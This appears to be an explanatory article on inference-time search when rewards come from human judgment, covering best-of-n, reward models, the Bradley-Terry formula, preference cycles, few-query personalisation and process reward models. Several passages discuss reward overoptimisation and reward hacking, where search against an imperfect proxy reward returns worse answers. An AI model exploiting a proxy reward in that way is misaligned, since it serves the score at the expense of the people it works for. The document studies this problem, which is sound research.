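# Search at inference time when the reward comes from human judgment

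## How searching for a better answer works when people are the judges

A language model writes by choosing one fragment of text after another at random, using probabilities it computes as it goes, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Search at inference time (when a trained model is run) makes use of this variation by generating many complete or partial answers to a single request and keeping whichever score best. This takes extra computation but doesn't change the model.

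The result of the search depends on where the score comes from. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but the score for a summary, a letter of condolence or a picture has to come from people, either directly or through a model that predicts what people would choose.

### One request through best-of-n

The simplest form of search is best-of-n, which draws n complete outputs, called candidates, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, includes an example that shows what the score has to measure. A young man writes that he is nervous about his first ever date, a cycle ride to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and asks for tips. The task is to summarise his post in fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments).

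Suppose n is 16. The software sends the post sixteen times to the reference model, the unchanged model that supplies the candidates, and collects sixteen summaries. A judge, meaning whatever scores or compares the candidates, gives each summary a score. The software returns only the summary with the highest score.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes soft best-of-n, in which the software picks one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If λ = 1 and two candidates score 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. A very large λ reproduces ordinary best-of-n, and a λ near zero ignores the scores.

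Best-of-n is crude, but it works well enough to compete with training. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser, best-of-64 outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning. That may be partly because the model visited many more websites over its 64 attempts. Even best-of-4 significantly increased how often people preferred the model's answers.

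### When no program can check the answer

Sriraman and Block (2026) recount in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that early work on drawing many samples concentrated on tasks with a known right answer. The score on these tasks is typically 1 or 0, depending on whether, for example, a proof is valid or code passes its tests, and the search ends once a candidate passes a sound checker. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) attribute the difficulty of such tasks to exploration, since correct outputs may be rare.

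The beach summary has no such checker, so which version is better depends on what readers think. The poster's own summary included his earlier relationship and said he was terrified, while a summary by one of the OpenAI models included the cycling and said he was a bit nervous.

Automatic metrics are poor substitutes for human readers. ROUGE, a standard metric, measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with their human labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from ordinary supervised models. On pairs from their better models, which were trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A model trained to predict the labellers' choices agreed with them on 62% of those pairs.

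Tasks that a program can check and tasks that people must judge overlap somewhat. A program can confirm that code runs, but helpfulness, tone and style are still matters of opinion.

### Choosing, labelling and grading

"Human judgment" can enter this process at three points, and papers do not always make clear which they mean.

A person can read the sixteen summaries and pick one. This is the most direct arrangement but the least practical, since someone has to read all sixteen for every request. People can instead label data long before the request arrives, by comparing pairs of outputs on other requests. Developers train a reward model on those choices, and the model then judges the candidates, so nobody reads them. Finally, a person can grade the search by comparing its answer with one from another system. This grading has no influence on what the search returns.

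In the literature, people usually act as judges by labelling the data used to train a reward model. Sriraman and Block describe selection by a learned reward as standard practice wherever no ground truth is available. Stiennon and colleagues used people for both labelling and grading. Their labellers spent thousands of hours comparing pairs of summaries to produce the training data, and later compared the finished systems' summaries with those the Reddit posters had written.

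Much of the research uses a reward model in place of human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how quality changes as search gets more intense, but human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements this required. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, searched against the smaller models, and used the gold model to grade the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same design with newer components. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplies up to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the smaller models trained on those comparisons have 0.6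 to 4 billion parameters.

These experiments are good evidence about how a small judge's errors behave under search, and no human panel could have produced measurements on that scale. They are weaker evidence about people. The gold model only approximates human taste, and the experiments treat its mistakes about people as correct. Gao and colleagues also always marked the output with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas human raters disagree with each other and with themselves.

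Human evaluation is still the gold standard, according to Liu and colleagues, but it is expensive, so many benchmarks rely partly or wholly on language models prompted to act as graders.

### From choices to scores

Labellers compare, yet best-of-n needs a number for each candidate. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a score r, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

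P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, that a judge prefers A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons can be used to estimate only the differences between scores. The zero point is a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scale so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Some versions of the formula divide the gap by a noise scale, and a larger noise scale moves every probability closer to 50%.

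To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of outputs that people have compared. The model scores both outputs in each pair, the formula turns the two scores into a probability for the labeller's choice, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the labeller preferred A and the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the penalty is 0.31. If the model instead scores A at 1 and B at 2, the probability of the labeller's choice is only 27% and the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset, which raises the scores of preferred outputs relative to the ones they were chosen over. This is maximum likelihood estimation. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed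 features, it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features.

A reward model makes search easier because it needs only sixteen scores to rank sixteen candidates, whereas comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons. Ordinary best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by the same number above 1 doesn't change which candidate it picks. In soft best-of-n, multiplying the scores this way has the same effect as raising λ.

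A reward model only estimates what people prefer. The score that the search maximises is called the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to track is called the true reward. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the two are likely to differ because the reward model has limited capacity and is trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. They had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then looked at the cases where the edits made the summary shorter. A separate group of people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A best-of-16 search using that model would presumably return somewhat longer summaries than readers want, and with enough candidates such errors can make the chosen answer worse.

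### How far selection moves the output

Two formulas about best-of-n recur throughout the literature. The first uses KL divergence to measure how far the search has shifted the selected outputs from the reference model's ordinary ones. The KL divergence is an average over the outputs the search returns. The quantity averaged is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the search made each output than the reference model alone would have, and the result is in nats. If the search discarded the lower-scoring half of the reference model's outputs, each remaining output would become twice as likely, and the KL divergence would be log 2, or 0.69 nats.

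For best-of-n, researchers usually take the KL divergence from the reference model to be log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation assumes that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. An output's rank u is the share of the reference model's outputs that score lower. For one sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n samples falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the chance of an output at rank u. With n = 16, an output at the very top becomes 16 times as likely and one in the middle about 2,000 times less likely. The logarithm of the factor is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm under best-of-n, and log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. For n = 16, it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

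The second formula gives the win rate against the reference model, which is the share of comparisons in which the selected output beats one fresh sample, with ties counting half. When the judge's own score decides the comparisons, the win rate is n/(n + 1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose we draw n + 1 samples, give n of them to best-of-n and use the other as the opponent. Each sample is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins the rest of the time. For n = 16, the win rate is 16/17, or about 94%.

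| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate by the judge's own score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The last row comes from a real experiment in which Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 candidates to test predictions they had made from runs of up to 1,000. Each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples, which is why OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

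The win-rate column is based on the judge's own scores. A judge that scored answers at random would also reach 94% at n = 16, but people would prefer its choice only half the time. How much readers benefit depends on how closely the proxy reward tracks the true one.

For years papers stated the KL formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output almost every time, which makes that output about twice as likely as before. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The win rate also levels off, at 75%, because the opponent draws the better output half the time, and each of those ties counts as half a win.

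This hardly matters for long, open-ended text. If no single output has a probability above one in a million, their bound puts the error at n = 16 below 0.0005 nats. It does matter for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps giving the same few answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the KL result differently, using the largest of n exponential random variables, and the argument extends to continuous outputs such as images from diffusion models.

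KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Even two ways of sampling can differ. If the software keeps drawing until a candidate lands in the top sixteenth of the reference model's range, it needs sixteen draws on average, as many as best-of-16, and the formulas in Beirami and colleagues give a win rate of 96.9% at 2.77 nats. Best-of-n would reach about 97.7% at the same divergence, but would need about 42 draws. The choice of method therefore depends on whether it matters more to save computation or to stay close to the reference model.

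### Searching through unfinished answers

Best-of-n completes every candidate, even one that went wrong in its first sentence. Other methods evaluate outputs before they are complete. Beam search extends several partial outputs at once and, after each step, keeps only the few with the highest scores. Tree search keeps a branching record of partial outputs so it can return to an earlier fork when a continuation turns out badly, and it often judges a fork by completing it several times and averaging the final scores. Particle methods keep a population of partial outputs and resample it at random as they go, so that promising ones are copied and weak ones tend to be dropped. Blockwise best-of-n picks the best of several continuations one block of text at a time; Beirami and colleagues report that it generally needs about a tenth as many candidates as ordinary best-of-n for a similar trade-off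 between reward and KL divergence. All of these methods need some way to value an unfinished output, but people find it much easier to say which of two finished summaries they like than to value half of one. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish outcome-level rewards, which arrive only when the output is complete, from step-level rewards, which arrive at the end of each reasoning step. A model that supplies step-level rewards is called a process reward model.

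### Is there a true reward?

Nobody has ever observed the true reward, which the account so far has treated as a number that labellers report imperfectly. Labellers only say which of two summaries is better, without scoring either one. Given this, Sriraman and Block ask in what sense a ground-truth reward exists at all, and they call the expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct".

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that how often people prefer one answer to another is determined by how each compares with a third. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2 and 7 to 3. The formula multiplies them to get 7 to 2, which means people must prefer A to C about 78% of the time. If they do so only 65% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results. The scores would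 still rank the three answers correctly, but the predicted percentages would be wrong.

Sometimes a group's majority preferences don't form a consistent ranking. If three labellers rank three summaries A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this pattern, which is known in voting theory as a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if there are no such cycles. They also prove that when the rankings of three or more labellers vary at random around a set of underlying weights, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 very fast as the number of responses grows.

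A single cycle among mediocre candidates would not affect a search for only the top one. But a companion result shows that, under similar assumptions, the chance that any response beats every other by a majority shrinks towards zero as the number of responses grows, so a large enough pool may have no best candidate for best-of-n to find. With three labellers, the chance falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

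It is much less clear how often this happens with real readers, because the theorems rest on a model of how rankings vary. Some measurements exist for machine judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, includes a test of whether individual language models contradict themselves in this circular way. GPT-4o did so in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. Although these judges are older models and not people, the rates suggest that cycles are a routine problem in practice.

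Developers disagree about how to handle preference cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, treats cycles largely as a data-quality problem. Its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles and contradict a reward model checked against human-verified data. Others treat cycles as real preferences and stop giving each response a single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a general preference model that assigns each response a list of numbers and computes a score for each pair, with the sign flipping when the two responses are swapped. This model can represent cycles, but because responses no longer have individual scores, the search can't return the highest-scoring one. It needs another rule, such as returning the candidate that wins the largest share of its comparisons.

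Because of such doubts, some authors evaluate search by win rate instead of expected reward. Win rate needs only comparisons, which are what people provide. Zhang and Ranganath think any evaluation based on preference data should have two properties: it should rise when people are more likely to prefer the output, and it should weight each request and each output by how often it occurs. They prove that the only measures with both properties are win rate and its variants, which average an increasing transformation of the preference probability instead of the probability itself. Expected reward is one such variant, but only if the Bradley-Terry formula holds.

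Sriraman and Block discard the reward values but still define a win by which of two outputs has the higher true reward. This assumes a consistent ranking, so a cycle of preferences would break their definition too. Win rate also depends on the opponent and doesn't measure how large each win or loss is. A system that gives slightly better answers to 94 requests in 100 has a win rate of 94%, whether its other six answers are disastrous or only trivially worse.

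The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. Huang and colleagues used expected true reward in an earlier analysis and found best-of-n statistically suboptimal. Sriraman and Block instead use win rate, with a correspondingly different measure of the reward model's error, and prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

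## When people can give only a few verdicts

A reward is sparse when the search receives it only rarely. With human judges the simplest cause is that models write quickly and people read slowly, so there are far more candidates than verdicts. (Delay is a separate difficulty, since people can usually judge only finished outputs.)

A knockout finds a favourite among unfamiliar candidates with the fewest pairwise comparisons. Every candidate except the winner has to lose once, so 16 candidates take 15 comparisons and 1,024 take 1,023. At 30 seconds per comparison, that is seven and a half minutes for 16 candidates and about 8.5 hours for 1,024. These times assume one answer per pair, and repeating questions to cancel out a rater's errors would multiply them.

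### Finding the best candidate with few questions

Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, also known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, and each pull of an arm gives one random payout. The gambler wants to find the machine with the highest average payout in as few pulls as possible, regardless of the money won along the way. In a search with human judges, each candidate is an arm and each question to a person is a pull.

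*Open Problem* (2023), a short theory note, distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the fixed-confidence version, questions continue until the chance of a wrong choice falls below a set level, such as 5%, and the aim is to use as few questions as possible on average. In the fixed-budget version, the number of questions is set in advance, and the aim is to make a wrong choice as unlikely as possible. Theorists have a complete account of how many questions the fixed-confidence version needs in the long run, but they know little about the fixed-budget version, which is the one that applies when a user will answer only ten questions.

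If each question asks for a comparison of two candidates, the problem is a dueling bandit. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes one strategy for it, using a language model's own preferences in place of a person's. The software estimates every candidate's Bradley-Terry score and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. To choose a pair, it draws two candidates at random, each with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. The judge compares them and the software updates its estimates. Weak candidates soon stop being drawn, which leaves more comparisons for the strong ones.

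The number of verdicts needed can fall much further if the software has information about how the candidates resemble one another. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives the example of an eye test. An optician can find a good prescription among millions by asking a handful of "better or worse?" questions, because the optician understands how the lenses relate to each other.

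The mathematical version represents each option as a known point in d-dimensional space and assumes that a person prefers whichever of two options is closer to an ideal point. The points equally far from both options form a boundary, and the person's answer shows which side of it the ideal point is on. After a few answers, most of the remaining comparisons follow from the geometry, and the algorithm requests answers only for pairs that are still undecided.

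Fully ranking 1,024 unrelated options takes at least 8,769 comparisons. If the options lie in two dimensions, fewer rankings are possible, and Jamieson and Nowak's count of them lowers that minimum to about 37. For n options in d dimensions, the average number of comparisons their algorithm needs grows only in proportion to d × log n. But the software must choose each comparison based on earlier answers. If it picked pairs at random, it would need almost all of the 523,776 possible comparisons to be sure of the ranking.

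### How UserAlign chooses its questions

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to a generative model and a single user, with a method called UserAlign.

1. The user makes a request and the model generates a fixed pool of candidates. In the main experiments, half came directly from the request. For the other half, the model first listed different interests a user might have and then wrote one answer for each.
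2. A separate pretrained model turns each candidate into a list of numbers, 64 for a text or 512 for an image, so that similar candidates have similar lists. UserAlign represents the user's taste as a list of weights of the same length, and a candidate's score is the weighted sum of its numbers.
3. The software finds the weights that best fit the user's answers so far. The candidate with the highest score under those weights becomes the current favourite.
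4. The software looks for the strongest challenger. It considers all the weights that are still compatible with the answers, and finds the candidate that could beat the favourite by the largest margin under any of them.
5. If that margin is within a chosen tolerance, the search stops and returns the favourite. Otherwise the user compares the favourite with the challenger, and the software goes back to step 3.

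The number of questions depends on which weights count as "still compatible". Pădurean and colleagues first analyse a cautious version, which keeps any weights that fit the answers nearly as well as the best ones, since a user may sometimes pick the worse candidate by chance. They prove that, with high probability, this version returns a candidate within the tolerance of the best in the pool. But it learns very slowly. In tests on food recommendations, with GPT-4o-mini playing the users and a tolerance of 0.5, it was still asking questions when it reached the limit of 199.

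UserAlign itself treats every answer as consistent and error-free. After each comparison, it throws out all the weights under which the user would have chosen the other candidate. With the same simulated users and tolerance, it stopped after about 11 questions on average, and its choice beat the model's default answer every time. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task.

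The drawback is that a single careless click can rule out the weights that describe what the user likes. UserAlign is partly protected because it picks the favourite using the weights that best fit all the answers, so later answers can outweigh a mistake. If the answers contradict each other so that no weights remain, the software falls back on the best-fitting ones. No challenger can then beat the favourite, so the search stops, perhaps too early.

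UserAlign saves little on a small pool if the tolerance is zero. In that setting, it asked the simulated users about 19 questions to choose among 20 food suggestions, the same as a knockout, and about 49 to choose among 40 images, ten more than a knockout. This is probably because almost any ranking of 20 candidates fits some set of 64 weights, so the geometry alone rules out few rankings. The advantage is clearer with large pools. With 1,000 food suggestions, UserAlign's choice after 20 questions beat the default answer 96.7% of the time. A knockout would have needed 999 comparisons, but finding the best of 1,000 is harder than beating the default.

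### What happened with real users

Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants chose either among 20 short texts answering a question about food, using up to 10 comparisons, or among 40 images, using up to 20. Both limits are about half the number of comparisons a knockout tournament would need. Some participants played a persona described on the screen, and others followed their own taste.

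The study compared UserAlign with two baselines. One picks a candidate from the pool at random, with no input from the participant. The other collects as many comparisons from the participant as UserAlign does, but on random pairs, then fits the weights and returns the highest-scoring candidate. At the end of the session, participants compared the selected candidates with the model's default answer, generated with randomness turned off. They didn't know which method had selected each candidate. Sessions averaged 7.5 minutes, or roughly 25 seconds per comparison.

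The table gives the win rates against the default answer.

| Task | Whose taste | Questions | Random candidate | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food texts | Persona | 5 | 44.2% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Food texts | Persona | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food texts | Own | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food texts | Own | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | Persona | 10 | 46.9% | 75.6% | 81.7% |
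| Images | Persona | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images | Own | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | Own | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Each win rate for the two questioning methods comes from 120 sessions and has a standard error of about 3 to 4 percentage points. Each of the random candidate's rates comes from 240 comparisons.

Most of the benefit comes from asking questions, even random ones. A random candidate loses to the default answer more often than it wins, but five questions about random pairs bring the win rate above 70%. Choosing the questions carefully adds another 1.5 to 11 points. The gain is smallest for people judging images by their own taste, where a difference of about 3 points after 20 questions could easily be chance. People playing a persona had a written description to consult, which probably made their answers more consistent and so closer to what UserAlign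 assumes.

Participants only compared UserAlign's choice with the default, so the study doesn't show how often that choice was their favourite in the pool. The study also didn't include a knockout as a baseline.

### Getting more out of each answer

UserAlign starts afresh with every request, even from the same person. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) instead learn a small set of base reward functions from many users' comparisons and treat each person's taste as a weighted mixture of these functions. A new user answers 10 to 20 questions, chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights, and the resulting reward can guide answers to other requests. With real users, this approach had a 67% win rate against GPT-4o's default answers. UserAlign's win rates are higher, but its users had just spent several minutes comparing candidates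 for the same request.

In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) start with no preference data. Users arrive one after another, and the software uses completed sessions to improve its first guess about the next user's preferences. Their measure of success also counts the quality of both answers in every comparison, because the user has to read both. In tests with simulated students and six teaching styles, the method recovered 44–48% of the quality lost by showing random pairs instead of each student's two best options. They have not yet tested it on real students.

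People can also explain their choices. In Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), *From Weights to Words*, 450 people each made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and 449 people each made 20 choices between films. In some conditions, after each choice, the software showed its guesses about the person's reasons, such as a liking for emotional depth, and the person could correct them. Corrections improved predictions of other choices about dilemmas by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the form of feedback. For films, one form improved predictions by 2.6 points and the other didn't improve them. The corrections helped most when the software had seen only a few choices, as it would in a search with a small budget.

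### Coarse grades

Another way to use fewer verdicts is to have people grade candidates one at a time, because 16 grades are enough to sort 16 candidates into levels. But several candidates may share the top level. Suppose readers grade the summaries of the beach post from 1 to 5, and one summary in five earns a 5. A pool of 16 then contains about three 5s on average, and the software can only choose among them at random.

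More search doesn't help much after that. With 16 candidates there is already a 97% chance of at least one 5. With 64, about 13 would tie at 5, but the one the software returned would be no better, on average, than any other summary with a 5. Tied candidates can differ a lot in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four receive the same grade, a random choice among them has an average quality of only about 0.74.

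Measurements of how often ties occur come from language models acting as judges. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models score responses to 4,000 prompts, about four per prompt. When the judges could only accept or reject, the top score was tied on 77–78% of prompts. On a scale from 1 to 5 the figure was 60–66%, and on a scale from 0 to 100 it was still 40–47%. Ties remained common on the longest scale because the judges gave mostly multiples of five and used some scores far more than others. This made the scale equivalent to one with about 7 to 12 equally used levels.

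Landesberg measured how well best-of-4 works when the judge often gives tied scores. GPT-5, grading from 0 to 100, gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. Selecting by its scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have. Ties were partly responsible, but GPT-5 also scored the better response higher in only 68% of the pairs where its scores differed.

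Asking the judge to compare responses directly can recover some of the lost information. On a set of 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflated the results. But with four candidates and a strict limit on the judge's computation, comparing every pair did worse than grading. Human graders may spread their grades differently from these models, but they also can't show on a five-point scale that one 5 is better than another.

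### Better, but good enough?

Comparisons can separate candidates that share a grade, but they don't show whether the winner is any good. If all sixteen summaries of the beach post omitted the date, best-of-16 would still return one of them. A reward model trained on comparisons can't be used to detect the problem, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose giving labellers an "outside option", which means that they can reject every response on offer. The reward model assigns this option a score of 0. If the responses have scores R₁, R₂ and so on, the probability that a labeller chooses response i is

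P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + …)

and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. Suppose two responses score 2 and 1. The formula gives a 67% chance that the labeller picks the first, 24% for the second and 9% for neither. If they score −1 and −2, the chance of neither rises to 67%. An ordinary comparison can't tell these cases apart, because the gap is 1 in both. With the outside option, a positive score means that a labeller would more often accept the response than reject it.

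The search can then stop early. Rho and Lee divide a budget of 32 candidates into two batches of 16. If the best candidate in the first batch scores above a threshold, the software returns it and skips the second batch. Otherwise it generates the second batch and checks again. If nothing passes, it can return the best candidate anyway or decline to answer, perhaps handing the request to a person.

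The threshold depends on the goal. For speed, it stays at zero. For reliability, it rises from 0.60 after 16 candidates to 0.75 after 32, because every extra candidate is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad one. Rho and Lee set these values using requests for which the model rarely produced anything acceptable. If F(r) is the share of candidates for those requests that score r or less, the threshold τ for n candidates satisfies

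F(τ)ⁿ = F(0)

The chance that all n candidates score below τ then equals the chance that a single candidate scores below zero. For example, if 90% of single candidates scored below zero, the threshold τ for 16 candidates would be the score that 99.3% of single candidates fall below.

In the tests, ordinary best-of-n accepted 104 bad answers with one candidate and 210 with 32, even though average quality rose. The reliability setting cut the 210 to 63, a 70% reduction, but approved only 66% of the acceptable answers, compared with 95% for ordinary best-of-32. Much of the reduction in bad answers accepted presumably comes from the stricter threshold, which ordinary best-of-32 could also use. The speed setting cut the average time by over 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but accepted 225 bad answers, slightly more than the ordinary method. The two headline gains come from different settings,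 so a developer would have to choose between them.

The test was also very narrow. A very small language model (270 million parameters) continued film reviews, and an answer counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it as positive. The labellers were simulated by adding random noise to the classifier's scores, so the experiment did not test whether real people would use the outside option consistently, or would reject more answers as they grew tired or came to expect better ones.

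## When the verdict comes only at the end

An outcome-level reward arrives only with the finished answer, so even a search with plenty of verdicts can lack guidance before then. Beam search, tree search and particle methods have to decide partway through which candidates to drop. The first ten words of a condolence letter, for example, give a reader little to judge, so the software has to guess what verdict the finished letter would get.

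### The value of an unfinished answer

This guess is usually an estimate of the partial output's value, which is the average reward of the reference model's completions. If half the completions of a two-sentence opening would score 3 and the other half 1, the opening has a value of 2. In tasks with a right answer, the reward is 1 or 0, so the value is the probability that the final answer will be correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses this definition.

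Value depends on the model as well as the text. An ambitious opening has a low value if the model usually continues it badly, even if a better writer could finish it well. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines value more generously, by whether any continuation would reach a correct solution.

Tree search often estimates the value of a partial letter by completing it several times and averaging the final scores. The judge never has to read a fragment, but it has to score many finished letters. With 8 partial letters at each of 10 steps and 4 completions of each, there are 320 to score. Few people would read that many, so in practice the judge has to be a reward model. The average is also noisy. If the completions' scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average of four has a standard error of 0.5.

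The alternative is to train a model that predicts the value directly. The software generates many complete outputs in advance and scores each one. It then cuts each output off at various points and labels every resulting fragment with the final score. Training minimises the average of

(predicted value of the fragment − final score)²

The mean is the guess with the smallest average squared error, so with enough data the predictions should approach the true values. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a popular recent approach but notes that limited data and imperfect training leave errors in practice.

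The result is one kind of process reward model. In principle, this method extends to human judgment without anyone rating unfinished letters. People compare finished letters, a reward model learns from their choices, and the process reward model learns from the reward model's scores. But the process reward model inherits the reward model's mistakes and adds its own.

### Asking people about each step

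People can also label the steps themselves. In the best-known example, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. Labellers then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the training used labels only up to the first mistake. To make the most of the labellers' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that reached the wrong answer but scored highly with the current process reward model.

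The trained process reward model scored a whole solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct. When it chose among many complete solutions to each of 500 test problems, its choice was correct for 78.2% of them. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it chose a correct one for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. This is strong evidence that step labels can improve best-of-n. Lightman and colleagues scored only complete solutions, so their results aren't evidence about pruning.

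A label for correctness is also different from a value, because a correct step can still lead nowhere.

Step labels remain expensive and, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), still come mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes human labels as costly and hard to scale, and automated alternatives as limited to narrow domains such as mathematics.

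A more basic problem with essays and conversations is that it isn't clear what a step would be. In a proof, one false line can invalidate everything after it, so a labeller can look for the first mistake. A sentence in a letter of condolence is rarely correct or incorrect. It may seem cold until the next sentence explains it, and a dull opening can still lead to a good letter. In a conversation, whether a question was worth asking depends partly on the other person's reply.

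Software can always divide a text into pieces. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) mentions heuristics such as cutting at tokens where the model was very unsure what came next, but the resulting pieces need not match anything a reader would judge. Even in logic and linear algebra, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports failures with steps cut at sentence boundaries, line breaks or explicit tags. Across three model sizes and two datasets, none of the process rewards tried gave a useful training signal, and the plausible ones differed greatly between tasks. However, that experiment tested training, not search.

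### STAIR: preferences between partial answers

Labellers could instead say which of two partial answers is more promising. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a process reward model on such comparisons, but the comparisons don't come from people.

STAIR trains a model to think through the risks of a request before answering. The model learns to write its reasoning in titled blocks, which supply the steps, and puts its final answer in the last block. The software then explores a tree of possible reasoning steps. At the end of each branch, the model rates its own answer for helpfulness (H) and safety (S), both from −1 to 1, and the reward is

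R = S × H + 2S

A safe and fully helpful answer gets 3, a safe refusal with H = 0 gets 2, and a fully helpful answer to a dangerous request gets −3. The tree search passes these rewards back to estimate the value of each partial answer. The software pairs partial answers with the same number of steps, treats the one with the higher value as preferred, and trains the process reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. It also trains on some pairs of complete answers.

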